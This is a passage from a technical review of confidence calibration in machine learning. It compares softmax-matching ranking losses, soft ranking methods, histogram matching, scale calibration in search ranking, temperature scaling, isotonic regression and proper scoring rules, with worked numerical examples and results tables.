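### Narrow targets and runaway errors

The softmax depends on the size of the differences between targets, so the choice of target affects how much the model can learn from the loss. If all targets lie between 0 and 1, no example can have more than $e\approx 2.7$ times the share of another. If they lie between 0.8 and 1, as they may late in training once the network has learned its training set, the largest possible ratio is about 1.22, and $P$ is almost uniform.

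Giving every example the same score then produces a very small loss. With a large batch of targets spread evenly from 0 to 1, equal scores have a loss of 0.082. With targets spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, the loss is only 0.0033, because the variance of the targets falls with the square of their range. LDDU multiplies its matching loss by 0.1, so equal scores would add only about 0.0003 to the total loss.

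Errors have the opposite problem because they have no upper limit. With cross-entropy as the target, $e^{t}=1/p_y$, so each example's share of the total is inversely proportional to the probability $p_y$ of its recorded label. Suppose that in a batch of 128 examples, the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 for 127 of them and 0.01 for the last. The last example gets 44% of the total. With a probability of 0.001, it would get 89%. One such example can provide most of the training signal in a batch, and when the network confidently contradicts a label, the label is often wrong.

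### A temperature inside the loss

A temperature $T$ gives some control over this. It divides both the targets and the scores before the softmax:

$$P=\text{softmax}(t/T),\qquad Q=\text{softmax}(s/T)$$

$T$ is used only in the training loss, unlike the temperature fitted in temperature scaling. The COLD fusion and LDDU formulas have no temperature, which is equivalent to setting $T = 1$.

The loss is still zero exactly when $s=t+c$, but the weight of each example changes. Near zero, the two-way loss is approximately the variance of $s-t$ under the new $P$, divided by $T^2$. The next table uses the same four targets in two cases. In one, the two lowest scores are in the wrong order (0.29 and 0.31 instead of 0.4 and 0.2). In the other, the two highest scores are in the wrong order (0.79 and 0.81 instead of 0.9 and 0.7). The losses are multiplied by $T^2$ to make them comparable.

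| Temperature | Lowest two in the wrong order | Highest two in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006 | 0.0094 |
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 0.0059 | 0.0062 |

At a low temperature, almost all the weight goes to the examples with the highest targets. If the targets are errors, these are the network's worst predictions, which would suit a doctor who can check only a few cases. The same temperature can do harm if the targets are shares of correct predictions, because the weight then goes to the safest predictions and the order of the doubtful ones has little effect on the loss. A low temperature also widens the gaps between nearly equal targets, but it magnifies the noise in them by the same factor.

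At a high temperature $T$, every example has nearly equal weight, and the loss approaches the unweighted variance of $s-t$ divided by $T^2$. Raising $T$ therefore weakens the matching loss relative to any other terms in the training objective. The same problem arises in distillation, which trains a small "student" network to match the softmax outputs of a larger "teacher". *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) multiplies the divergence by $T^2$ to keep its gradients comparable with those of the classification loss.

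The free constant also appears in distillation. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (2021) explains that, at a high enough temperature, minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits if both sets average zero. In its experiments, the teacher's logits summed to almost zero, but the logits of a student trained on the KL divergence had a sum far from zero.

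Using a different temperature on each side would change what the loss enforces. With $T_s$ for the scores and $T_t$ for the targets, it is zero when

$$s=\frac{T_s}{T_t}\,t+c$$

If this ratio were also learned during training, the loss would allow any increasing straight-line relation between scores and targets, which is much closer to the correlation that Tellamekala and colleagues describe. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) similarly adjusts the teacher's scores in search, multiplying them by a positive slope and adding an intercept before the student learns from them, because a ranking loss leaves the scores' level arbitrary and their scale may not suit the student.

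### Right-or-wrong targets

So far, each target has been an exact number. Suppose instead that each target is a single outcome, 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the prediction on example $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. $P$ is then random because the outcomes are, and the best scores are those that minimise the average loss over many draws.

For $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the minimum is where $Q$ equals the average of $P$. Example $i$ contributes $e$ to the softmax with probability $p_i$ and 1 otherwise, so its average contribution is

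$$p_i\,e+(1-p_i)=1+(e-1)\,p_i$$

In a large batch the sum of all contributions barely varies from draw to draw, so the average share is proportional to this number. The best scores are therefore

$$s_i=\ln\bigl(1+(e-1)\,p_i\bigr)+c$$

This function always rises with $p_i$, so the order is right. The values are distorted, as the middle column shows for $c=0$:

| True likelihood $p$ | $\ln(1+(e-1)p)$ | $\ln p$ |
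|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −1.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | −0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The distortion is largest near $p=0.42$, where the score is 0.12 too high. Scores for reliable predictions move closer together, so 0.7 and 0.9 end up 0.14 apart instead of 0.2, and scores for unreliable predictions spread out. An accurate classifier makes mostly reliable predictions, so most of its scores would be too close together even after correcting their overall level.

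The last column applies to the usual softmax loss in search, which divides the 0/1 labels by their sum to get a distribution, instead of applying a softmax to them. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) shows that each item's softmax output then converges to its share of the true probabilities. This makes $e^{s_i}$ proportional to $p_i$, so $s_i$ equals $\log p_i$ plus a constant. This too preserves the order, but the distortion is much stronger because the logarithm falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

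The opposite direction of the divergence, $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, does not distort the scores. Its average depends on the average of $\ln P_i$, which is $p_i$ minus a term shared by the whole batch. The minimum is therefore at $s_i=p_i+c$ for any batch size. Adding the two directions, as COLD fusion and LDDU do, gives scores about halfway between their separate solutions. For noisy right-or-wrong targets, $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ alone would be the better choice.

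The same reasoning applies to noisy errors. $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ leads to the average error plus a constant, while $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ leads to the logarithm of the average of $e^{\text{error}}$, which gives rare large errors much more influence. If the errors are squares of draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, this logarithm is 0.11 when the normal distribution's variance is 0.1, and 0.46 when it is 0.3. At a variance of 0.5 or more, the average of $e^{\text{error}}$ is infinite, so in practice the few largest errors in the batch would determine the result.

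### Approximating the ranks themselves

A loss that enforced only order would compare ranks. Exact ranks have no useful gradient, so several groups have built smooth approximations of them. Comparing the "soft-ranking" of COLD fusion with these methods shows how far it is from actual ranking.

Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, treat a list of $n$ ranks as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The possible orderings of the ranks 1 to $n$ are the corners of a solid shape called the permutahedron. To compute soft ranks, the method divides the scores by a smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$, reverses their signs so that the highest score gets rank 1, and finds the nearest point in the permutahedron. The ranks are exact if that point is a corner and fractional otherwise.

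In their example, scores of 2.9, 0.1 and 1.2 with $\varepsilon=1$ give exactly the ranks 1, 3 and 2. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the result moves towards the centre of the shape, where all three ranks are 2. The ranks are exact whenever neighbouring scores differ by at least $\varepsilon$. For confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, $\varepsilon=1$ gives nearly equal soft ranks, between 2.485 and 2.515, while $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. But once the ranks are exact, small changes in the scores no longer affect them and the gradient vanishes, so $\varepsilon$ must be small enough to keep the ranks accurate but large enough for the model to train.

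Blondel and colleagues use soft ranks to train on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree. With exact ranks, the squeezed confidences for the four predictions have a correlation of 1 with the targets, and the misordered ones have 0.8, so this measure favors the squeezed confidences while the softmax-matching loss favors the misordered ones. The method's running time grows as $n\log n$, like ordinary sorting, whereas most earlier approximations needed time proportional to $n^2$ or $n^3$.

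*Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (Grover, Wang and colleagues, 2019) approximates the whole sorting operation. An exact sort can be written as a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones in which the 1 in row $r$ marks the item in place $r$. The paper's method, NeuralSort, replaces each row with a softmax, so that row $r$ contains a probability for each item. Each row has its largest entry in a different column, so the matrix still gives the exact order, and it approaches the permutation matrix as a temperature goes to zero.

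Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020), in *SoftSort*, found a simpler formula with the same properties. Row $r$ is the softmax of the negative distances between each score and the $r$-th largest score:

$$\text{row } r=\text{softmax}\left(-\frac{|s_{[r]}-s_j|}{\tau}\right)_{j=1,\dots,n}$$

where $s_{[r]}$ is the $r$-th largest score and $\tau$ is the temperature. For the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 with $\tau=0.1$, the first row is 0.87, 0.12, 0.01 and 0.00, and the second is 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 and 0.01.

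The first row of this matrix is the softmax of the scores, as Prillo and Eisenschlos point out. The softmax-matching loss therefore compares only that row, which describes which item ranks first, and omits the other $n-1$ rows. COLD fusion and LDDU use $\tau=1$, where even the first row reflects the gaps between the scores more than their order.

*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), a pair of software libraries, includes six ready-made soft sorting methods that can be used to build a loss on ranks, and compares their running time and memory use. Such a loss would constrain calibration even less than softmax matching does, because it would leave the level, scale and shape of the confidences completely free.

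### Matching histograms

Another way to compare uncertainty with error is to match their overall distributions. *Learning the Distribution of Errors in Stereo Matching* (Chen, Wang and Mordohai, 2023) does this in a network that estimates depth from two cameras. For every pixel, the network predicts the disparity (how far a point shifts between the left and right images) and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for that prediction.

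For each training batch, they build one histogram of the errors and another of the uncertainties. An ordinary histogram has no useful gradient, so each pixel instead spreads its count over several bins, with most of it going to the nearest ones. The loss is the KL divergence between the two histograms:

$$L_{div}=\sum_{j} H_{\text{error}}(j)\,\ln\frac{H_{\text{error}}(j)}{H_{\text{uncertainty}}(j)}$$

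The histogram-matching loss is also a KL divergence between errors and uncertainties, but it constrains different things. The softmax-matching loss has one entry per example, so it connects each score with its own target. A histogram has one entry per bin and doesn't record which pixel a value came from. If four pixels have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 3 and uncertainties of 3, 1, 0.2 and 0.1, the histograms are identical and the loss is zero, even though the ranking is exactly backwards. However, raising all the uncertainties by the same amount would generally change their histogram, so the histogram-matching loss does constrain their level.

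The pairing comes from a second loss, which Chen and colleagues apply to each pixel:

$$L_{log}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\frac{|\text{error}_i|}{\sigma_i}+\ln\sigma_i\right)$$

For a group of pixels that the network can't tell apart, this loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals their average absolute error, so it sets both the level and the order of $\sigma$ by itself. Chen and colleagues report that adding the histogram loss improved both the disparity and uncertainty estimates over the same network trained on the per-pixel loss alone.

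But the two losses are not minimized by quite the same uncertainties. Suppose all pixels are equally difficult and their errors average 1 but vary widely by chance. The per-pixel loss is lowest when every uncertainty is 1. The histogram loss is lowest when the uncertainties vary as widely as the errors, even though the network can't predict which pixels will have large errors. Chen and colleagues reduce this conflict by centring the first bin on the average error, so that most of the smaller errors fall into one bin and their spread has little effect.

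In *Audio-Driven Talking Face Video Generation with Joint Uncertainty Learning*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the same pair of losses for the pixels of generated faces. They argue that aligning the two distributions lets the uncertainty represent the error accurately, but this is true only when the per-pixel loss is also used.

### Fixing the level

The free constant has caused practical problems in search and advertising. An advertising system uses the predicted probability of a click to set prices, so a correct order isn't enough. *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a loss can't produce calibrated scores if adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. It also shows that the scores can drift during training. The gradients with respect to the scores sum to zero in every batch, but the examples share the network's weights,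 so each update can still shift the average score slightly, and the loss doesn't correct the shift.

The drift can be very large. On Istella, a collection of search results with relevance labels from 0 to 4, a network trained with the softmax loss still ranked results well, but its mean squared error was 16.8 million, which means its scores were typically off by about 4,000.

COLD fusion's variance regulariser gives some protection against drift by pulling every variance towards 1. But this anchors the uncertainty score at a value that depends on the number of feature dimensions, not on the size of the errors.

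One solution is to add a reference item with a fixed score. In Yan and colleagues' version, each list of search results gets an imaginary extra item with a score of 0 and a label $y_0$, which they tune. The real scores can't all move together any more, since that would change their distance from the reference. At the minimum,

$$y_0\,e^{s_i}=y_i$$

so each score can be converted into an expected label.

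The same idea would work for the softmax-matching loss. If one extra example has its score fixed at its target, its gap is zero, so the loss can be zero only if all the other gaps are zero. The scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0, which had zero loss without a reference, have a loss of 0.006 with a reference at 0.5. The effect weakens as the batch grows. By the variance approximation, one reference among 128 examples would add only about 0.0003 for the same error of 0.2, so the reference would need extra weight.

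The second solution is to add a loss that compares each score with its own label. Yan and colleagues combine the softmax loss with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label. The table shows some of their results with labels simplified to relevant or not relevant. NDCG measures ranking quality in the top ten results (higher is better), and ECE is computed within each query. After training, Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that turns scores into probabilities.

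| Method | NDCG, Web30K | ECE, Web30K | NDCG, Istella | ECE, Istella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss only | 0.457 | 0.114 | 0.638 | 0.018 |
| Softmax loss only | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.596 |
| Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.698 | 0.024 |
| Softmax and logistic loss | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.686 | 0.021 |
| Softmax loss with reference item | 0.501 | 0.160 | 0.698 | 0.023 |

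Both solutions remove most of the calibration error. The reference item preserves the ranking slightly better, and the added loss gives slightly better calibration. Neither clearly beats Platt scaling on these datasets, but Platt scaling can't stop the drift. In a Google advertising system that trained continuously for five months, the softmax loss alone left the average predicted click rate 99.6% below the existing logistic model's and lowered the ranking measure (AUC) by 1.8%. Platt scaling corrected the predicted click rate but not the ranking. Training with both losses kept the predicted click rate correct and raised AUC by 0.9%.

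Bai and colleagues show that an added loss can conflict with the ranking loss. The logistic loss leads to $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, whereas the softmax loss with normalised labels leads to $s=\ln p$ plus a constant. For two items with click probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the first loss requires a gap of 3.58 between the scores and the second a gap of 1.50, so training with both losses has to produce a gap somewhere in between.

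They remove the conflict by changing the ranking loss. Instead of $e^{s}$, each item's share is based on $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, the click probability that the logistic loss is already training:

$$\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(s_j)}\;\to\;\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Both losses are now lowest when $\sigma(s_i)=p_i$. Compared with the conflicting pair, the new pair improved both NDCG and ECE on all three public datasets. On Web30K, for example, it lowered ECE from 0.151 to 0.128. In a live test on YouTube Search, it raised the click rate by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

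Squared error pairs naturally with the softmax-matching loss. With exact targets, both losses are zero at $s=t$. With noisy targets, minimizing squared error gives the average target, and minimizing $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ gives the same result up to an additive constant. $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ would again pull the scores towards distorted values. Using squared error to fix the level of the scores makes them agree with the training targets, so if those targets overstate how often the network will be right on new data, the scores will too.

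Many search systems leave the level of their scores free in training and correct it afterwards. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) attributes its miscalibrated scores partly to the training losses and adds a separate calibration layer. *MLPlatt* (2026) converts ranking scores into click probabilities while keeping their order, and it calibrates better when it also uses context. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, preserve the order only among items with the same features. They argue that ideal calibration should also correct ranking mistakes, which a single increasing function of the score cannot do.

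## Comparison with temperature scaling

For classifiers, the usual way to correct confidence after training is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, so that the confidence on an input $x$ becomes

$$\hat q(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and a temperature below 1 raises it towards 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Chatbot users may know temperature as a setting that controls how varied the text is. They choose that value by hand, whereas calibration fits it to labelled data.

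### Fitting the temperature

Guo and colleagues keep the trained network fixed and choose the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy on labelled held-out data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that this cross-entropy is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum if the held-out data contain at least one error. A standard optimiser finds this minimum in about ten steps, which take a fraction of a second. The method also works when only the model's probabilities are available, because their logarithms can replace the logits without changing the result.

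If the ten invented predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE and AUROC come from a two-class problem, the best temperature is about 2.5. It lowers the highest confidence from 0.99 to 0.86 and the lowest from 0.61 to 0.54. ECE falls from 0.286 to 0.158, while AUROC stays at 0.79. Temperature scaling can't remove all of the remaining error, because the two least confident predictions are both wrong and a two-class confidence can't go below 0.5.

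Mattei and Loureiro describe another way to choose the temperature, which is to make the average confidence equal to the accuracy. For these ten predictions, that would give a temperature of about 5. A variant from 2021 chooses the temperature that minimizes calibration error. Ordinary ECE jumps when a prediction crosses from one bin to the next, so this variant uses a smooth version in which each prediction counts partly towards several bins. It consistently beat the cross-entropy fit across several datasets and calibration measures, and also did better when the test data differed from the training data.

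If the classifier makes no errors on the held-out data, cross-entropy keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted model becomes completely certain of every answer. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy makes no errors on 500 held-out examples 61% of the time. One remedy from Mattei and Loureiro is to keep the temperature at 1 or above.

### What each method changes

| | Temperature scaling | Ranking loss |
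|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | one number | all the network's weights |
| When | after training | during training |
| Cost for a finished network | a fraction of a second | a new training run |
| Data | labelled held-out examples | the training examples |
| Predicted classes | stay the same | may change |
| Main benefit | calibration | ranking |

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%. Moon and colleagues' ranking loss cut the ECE of a ResNet110 only from 16.6% to 11.5%. But it also cut AURC by 16%, whereas temperature scaling usually leaves AURC almost unchanged.

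If the network still has to be trained, a ranking loss adds little computation and needs no additional labels. Temperature scaling uses held-out labels, which are an advantage for calibration because the network has not already fitted them.

### When temperature scaling reorders inputs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as preserving the ranking of predictions, meaning that the top class stays the same. This ranking is the order of the classes for one input. AUROC and AURC depend on how different inputs are ordered by confidence, and temperature scaling can change that order.

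With two classes, the assumption is correct. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logits, confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three classes, it can fail:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | At $T=1.44$ | At $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| 3, 0, −40 | 0.953 | 0.889 | 0.818 |

To see why, write the confidence as

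$$\hat q=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the other classes and $\Delta_j$ is how far class $j$ lies below the top one. The first input has two rivals, both 4 below. The second has one rival that is closer, at 3 below, and another that is too far away to matter. Raising the temperature gives every rival more weight, and this costs the first input more because it has two of them. At very low temperatures, the closest rival determines the order of the inputs. At very high ones, the order depends on the gap between the top logit and the average logit.

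The effect can be much larger with many classes. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes has confidence 0.95 on one image, with the remaining 0.05 spread evenly over the other 99 classes, and 0.90 on another, with the remaining 0.10 on a single class. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 0.30 and the second to 0.75. Ranking inputs by the gap between their two largest logits would avoid this problem, since the temperature divides every gap by the same number.

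### How much the reordering matters

Rabanser and Papernot give their own three-class example but argue that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs, because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. This argument is too strong. The two curves in the table cross only at 1.44, but their order stays reversed at every higher temperature. Any pair whose curves cross between 1 and the fitted temperature changes places, and they do not show that such pairs are rare.

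Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, with five random seeds each, and measured ECE and excess AURC. Temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. The results were similar on CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars. In a preliminary test with the language model Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling again lowered ECE without improving the ranking.

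Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict each classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, this network predicted mistakes clearly better than the classifier's own confidence did, with or without temperature scaling. The features therefore contained information about errors that temperature scaling didn't use.

Temperature scaling may improve or worsen the order of inputs by confidence, because the temperature is fitted to make the probabilities more accurate, not to improve that order. Two earlier findings on selective classification that seem to conflict can therefore both be true. Rabanser and Papernot cite Galil and colleagues for small improvements from temperature scaling, and Zhu and colleagues for the view that calibration can make it harder to decide which predictions to reject. A user can check the effect by computing AUROC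 before and after scaling. If the original order was better, the user can still rank inputs by the unscaled confidence and use the scaled confidence as a probability.

### COLD fusion before and after scaling

Tellamekala and colleagues compared temperature scaling with their softmax-matching loss. They divided valence and arousal into three classes each, such as positive, neutral and negative, and measured the ECE of several emotion classifiers before and after scaling. Context fusion is the system most similar to theirs that doesn't use the matching loss.

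| Dataset and task | Context fusion, ECE before | After | COLD fusion, ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2019, valence | 0.069 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| AVEC 2019, arousal | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

In all four cases, COLD fusion without temperature scaling had a lower ECE than context fusion with it. The ranking loss may not explain this difference, because it trains the variances and not the class probabilities that ECE measures, so any effect on ECE is indirect. The random sampling of features or the variance regulariser could also have made the network less overconfident.

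Oddly, temperature scaling raised COLD fusion's ECE in two of the four cases. The paper's text describes ECE as falling for all models on AVEC, but the tables show that it rose for COLD fusion on valence and for prediction fusion on arousal.

The likely cause is the search for the temperature. Tellamekala and colleagues tried 100 random values between 0.01 and 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the validation set. A temperature of 1 leaves ECE unchanged, so a search that included 1 could not have raised ECE on the data used to choose the temperature. Yet on the AVEC validation set, ECE on valence rose from 0.037 to 0.043. Unless they chose the temperature on a different part of the data, the search must have missed the good values near 1. If they drew the values evenly from the whole range, there was only a 14% chance that at least one of the 100 fell between 0.5 and 2. Drawing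 evenly on a logarithmic scale would have put about 12 there.

On IEMOCAP, the temperature came from the validation set and the results from a separate test set, so the increase in ECE on arousal, from 0.011 to 0.020, could be due to chance. The test set is only part of one of five recording sessions. With 1,000 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy would have an ECE of nearly 0.04 from sampling noise alone. The noise is smaller if most predictions fall into a few bins, but the increase is still weak evidence that calibration got worse.

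The training method may also have put temperature scaling at a disadvantage. To handle unbalanced data, the researchers showed the networks more examples of rare classes and gave those classes more weight in the loss. This tends to make the probabilities of rare classes too high. A single temperature treats all classes alike, so it can't correct this bias. The tables are therefore reasonable evidence that COLD fusion was better calibrated to begin with, but they are a poor guide to what a well-fitted temperature could have achieved.

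### Ranking first, rescaling second

A ranking loss and temperature scaling can be used together, because rescaling can correct the values that the ranking loss leaves free. Pignet and colleagues point out that infinitely many scores rank inputs equally well, but only one of them is calibrated. Training therefore needs to find any score that orders inputs well, and rescaling can then convert it into the calibrated one.

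*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general case for leaving calibration until after training. It divides a classifier's cross-entropy into calibration error, which the best possible rescaling would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, so the usual practice of stopping where their total was lowest minimised neither. The paper proposes stopping where the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then calibrating the finished model. This gave a lower test loss across several types of network and data. The paper doesn't use a ranking loss, but its reasoning supports using one, because it implies that training should concentrate on the errors that rescaling can't fix.

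A ranking loss that lowers ECE straight after training is of little use if temperature scaling would have achieved the same in a fraction of a second. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Wang and colleagues that changing the training loss can improve calibration before rescaling but not after it. The fair comparison is therefore between two rescaled networks. After rescaling, COLD fusion still has a lower ECE than context fusion in three of the four cases in the table. Moon and colleagues' main results use unscaled confidences, so they don't show whether the improvement in ECE would survive rescaling. The improvement in AURC is more likely to survive, since temperature scaling has little effect on AURC.

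### When isotonic regression is the better second step

Temperature scaling needs logits or class probabilities, and many uncertainty scores are neither. The inverse variance norm in COLD fusion is a single number per frame, as is the output of a separate uncertainty head. For a classifier with such a score, the second step has to estimate how often predictions with each score are correct.

Isotonic regression does this by fitting a step function that never decreases as confidence rises. It chooses the steps to minimise the squared difference between the function and the outcomes, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For the ten invented predictions, it gives these values:

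| Original confidence | Outcomes | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61, 0.65 | both wrong | 0 |
| 0.72, 0.76 | one of two right | 0.5 |
| 0.84, 0.88, 0.93, 0.95 | three of four right | 0.75 |
| 0.97, 0.99 | both right | 1 |

On these ten predictions, ECE falls to 0. AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.875, because four of the five wrongly ordered pairs become ties. These figures overstate performance on new data, since isotonic regression maps a confidence of 0.97 to 1 based on only two examples. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it is much less prone to this overfitting.

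The ties can also do harm, because four of the predictions now share a value of 0.75 and nobody can tell which to check first. Isotonic regression preserves order between steps but not within them, though Rabanser and Papernot treat it as leaving the order intact. They do warn against histogram binning because it replaces all confidences in a bin with one value, and they cite Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), who found that binning consistently lowered AUROC. The remedy for isotonic regression is again to keep the original score for ranking and use the fitted value only as a probability.

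Isotonic regression is most useful when the shape of the relation between score and accuracy is unknown. This can happen with the softmax-matching loss, because right-or-wrong targets can distort its scores and the loss leaves a constant undetermined. With enough held-out data, isotonic regression can recover the correctness likelihood from these scores even if the distortion and the constant are unknown.

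The results of Guo and colleagues give some idea of when each method works better. SST is a collection of film reviews labelled by sentiment.

| Dataset and network | Classes | Held-out examples | ECE, uncalibrated | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, TreeLSTM | 2 | 872 | 6.63% | 1.65% | 1.84% |
| SST, TreeLSTM | 5 | 1,101 | 6.71% | 1.65% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 110 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.60% | 0.81% | 0.83% |
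| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 100 | 5,000 | 16.53% | 4.99% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 5.48% | 4.77% | 1.86% |

Isotonic regression did best here with the least held-out data, which is surprising for such a flexible method. The number of classes seems to matter more than the amount of data. Guo and colleagues fitted a separate step function for each class and then combined them, which becomes harder as classes are added and can change the predicted class. Berta and colleagues also consider isotonic regression a good method for two classes but see serious drawbacks when there are more.

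A ranking loss needs only the simpler version of isotonic regression, which fits one step function relating the confidence in the predicted class to whether the prediction was right. The only outcomes are then right and wrong, however many classes the network has, and the predicted class can't change. The table doesn't include this version, so it probably understates how well isotonic regression would work after a ranking loss.

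### A separate temperature for each input

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. More flexible methods must either be nonlinear or risk changing predictions. One nonlinear method uses a small neural network to choose a temperature for each input.

Using a small network to set a separate temperature for each input removes the limit on reordering. Unless two classes tie for first place, the right temperature can give an input any confidence between $1/K$ and 1, so the method can put the inputs in any order without changing any predictions. It could therefore achieve much of what a ranking loss does, but after training, if the network can recognise likely errors from the input or the classifier's features. It would need more labelled held-out data than ordinary temperature scaling because it has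 to learn which inputs are difficult as well as how overconfident the classifier is on average.

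## Comparison with proper scoring rules

Temperature scaling corrects the values of a model's confidences, while a ranking loss mainly corrects their order. A proper scoring rule can train both at once. It compares each confidence with the outcome of that one prediction, and the score is best on average when the confidence equals the true likelihood that the prediction is correct.

### The Brier score and the log loss

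Let $c$ be the confidence in a prediction, and let $z$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is $(c-z)^2$. The log loss is $-\ln c$ for a right prediction and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. At a confidence of 0.8, a right prediction has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log loss of 0.22, while a wrong one has a Brier score of 0.64 and a log loss of 1.61.

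If the correctness likelihood is $\eta$, the expected Brier score is

$$\eta(1-c)^2+(1-\eta)c^2=(c-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the confidence, and the squared term is zero only when $c=\eta$. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The log loss is also strictly proper. The expected log loss exceeds its best possible value by the KL divergence between the true probabilities $(\eta,1-\eta)$ and the reported ones $(c,1-c)$, which is zero only when they agree.

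Some similar-looking scores are not strictly proper. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives misclassification error as an example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts on the correct side of 1/2 score the same. The absolute difference $|c-z|$ isn't proper at all. Its expected value is linear in $c$, so for a prediction with a 0.7 likelihood of being correct, the best confidence is 1. *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) uses the absolute difference to analyse a loss that should raise confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong ones. This works if the model can tell the two apart, but otherwise the absolute difference rewards full confidence in predictions that are wrong 30% of the time.

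The same paper shows that cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the recorded label, can also conflict with the log loss for correctness. In its example, a classifier shown a picture of a cat gives "cat" a probability of 0.412 and a wrong class 0.455. A calibrator trained with cross-entropy raises the wrong class to 0.538, which increases the log loss for correctness from 0.61 to 0.77. This can happen because a lower temperature moves probability from the unlikely classes to both of the leading ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the conflict disappears, since cross-entropy is strictly proper for all the class probabilities, including that of the predicted class.

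### Calibration error, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies the split to whether a classifier's top prediction is correct. Put predictions with the same confidence $c_i$ in one group. Let $w_i$ be the group's share of all predictions, $a_i$ its accuracy, and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Then

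$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(c_i-a_i)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Resolution is high when the groups differ a lot in accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on the overall accuracy, not on the model's uncertainty scores, so changing the confidences cannot reduce it.

Take again the model whose predictions have a correctness likelihood of 0.9 in one half of cases and 0.6 in the other. The accuracy is 0.75 and the uncertainty term is 0.1875. Here are four ways of assigning confidence to the two halves:

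| Confidence in the 0.9 half and the 0.6 half | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
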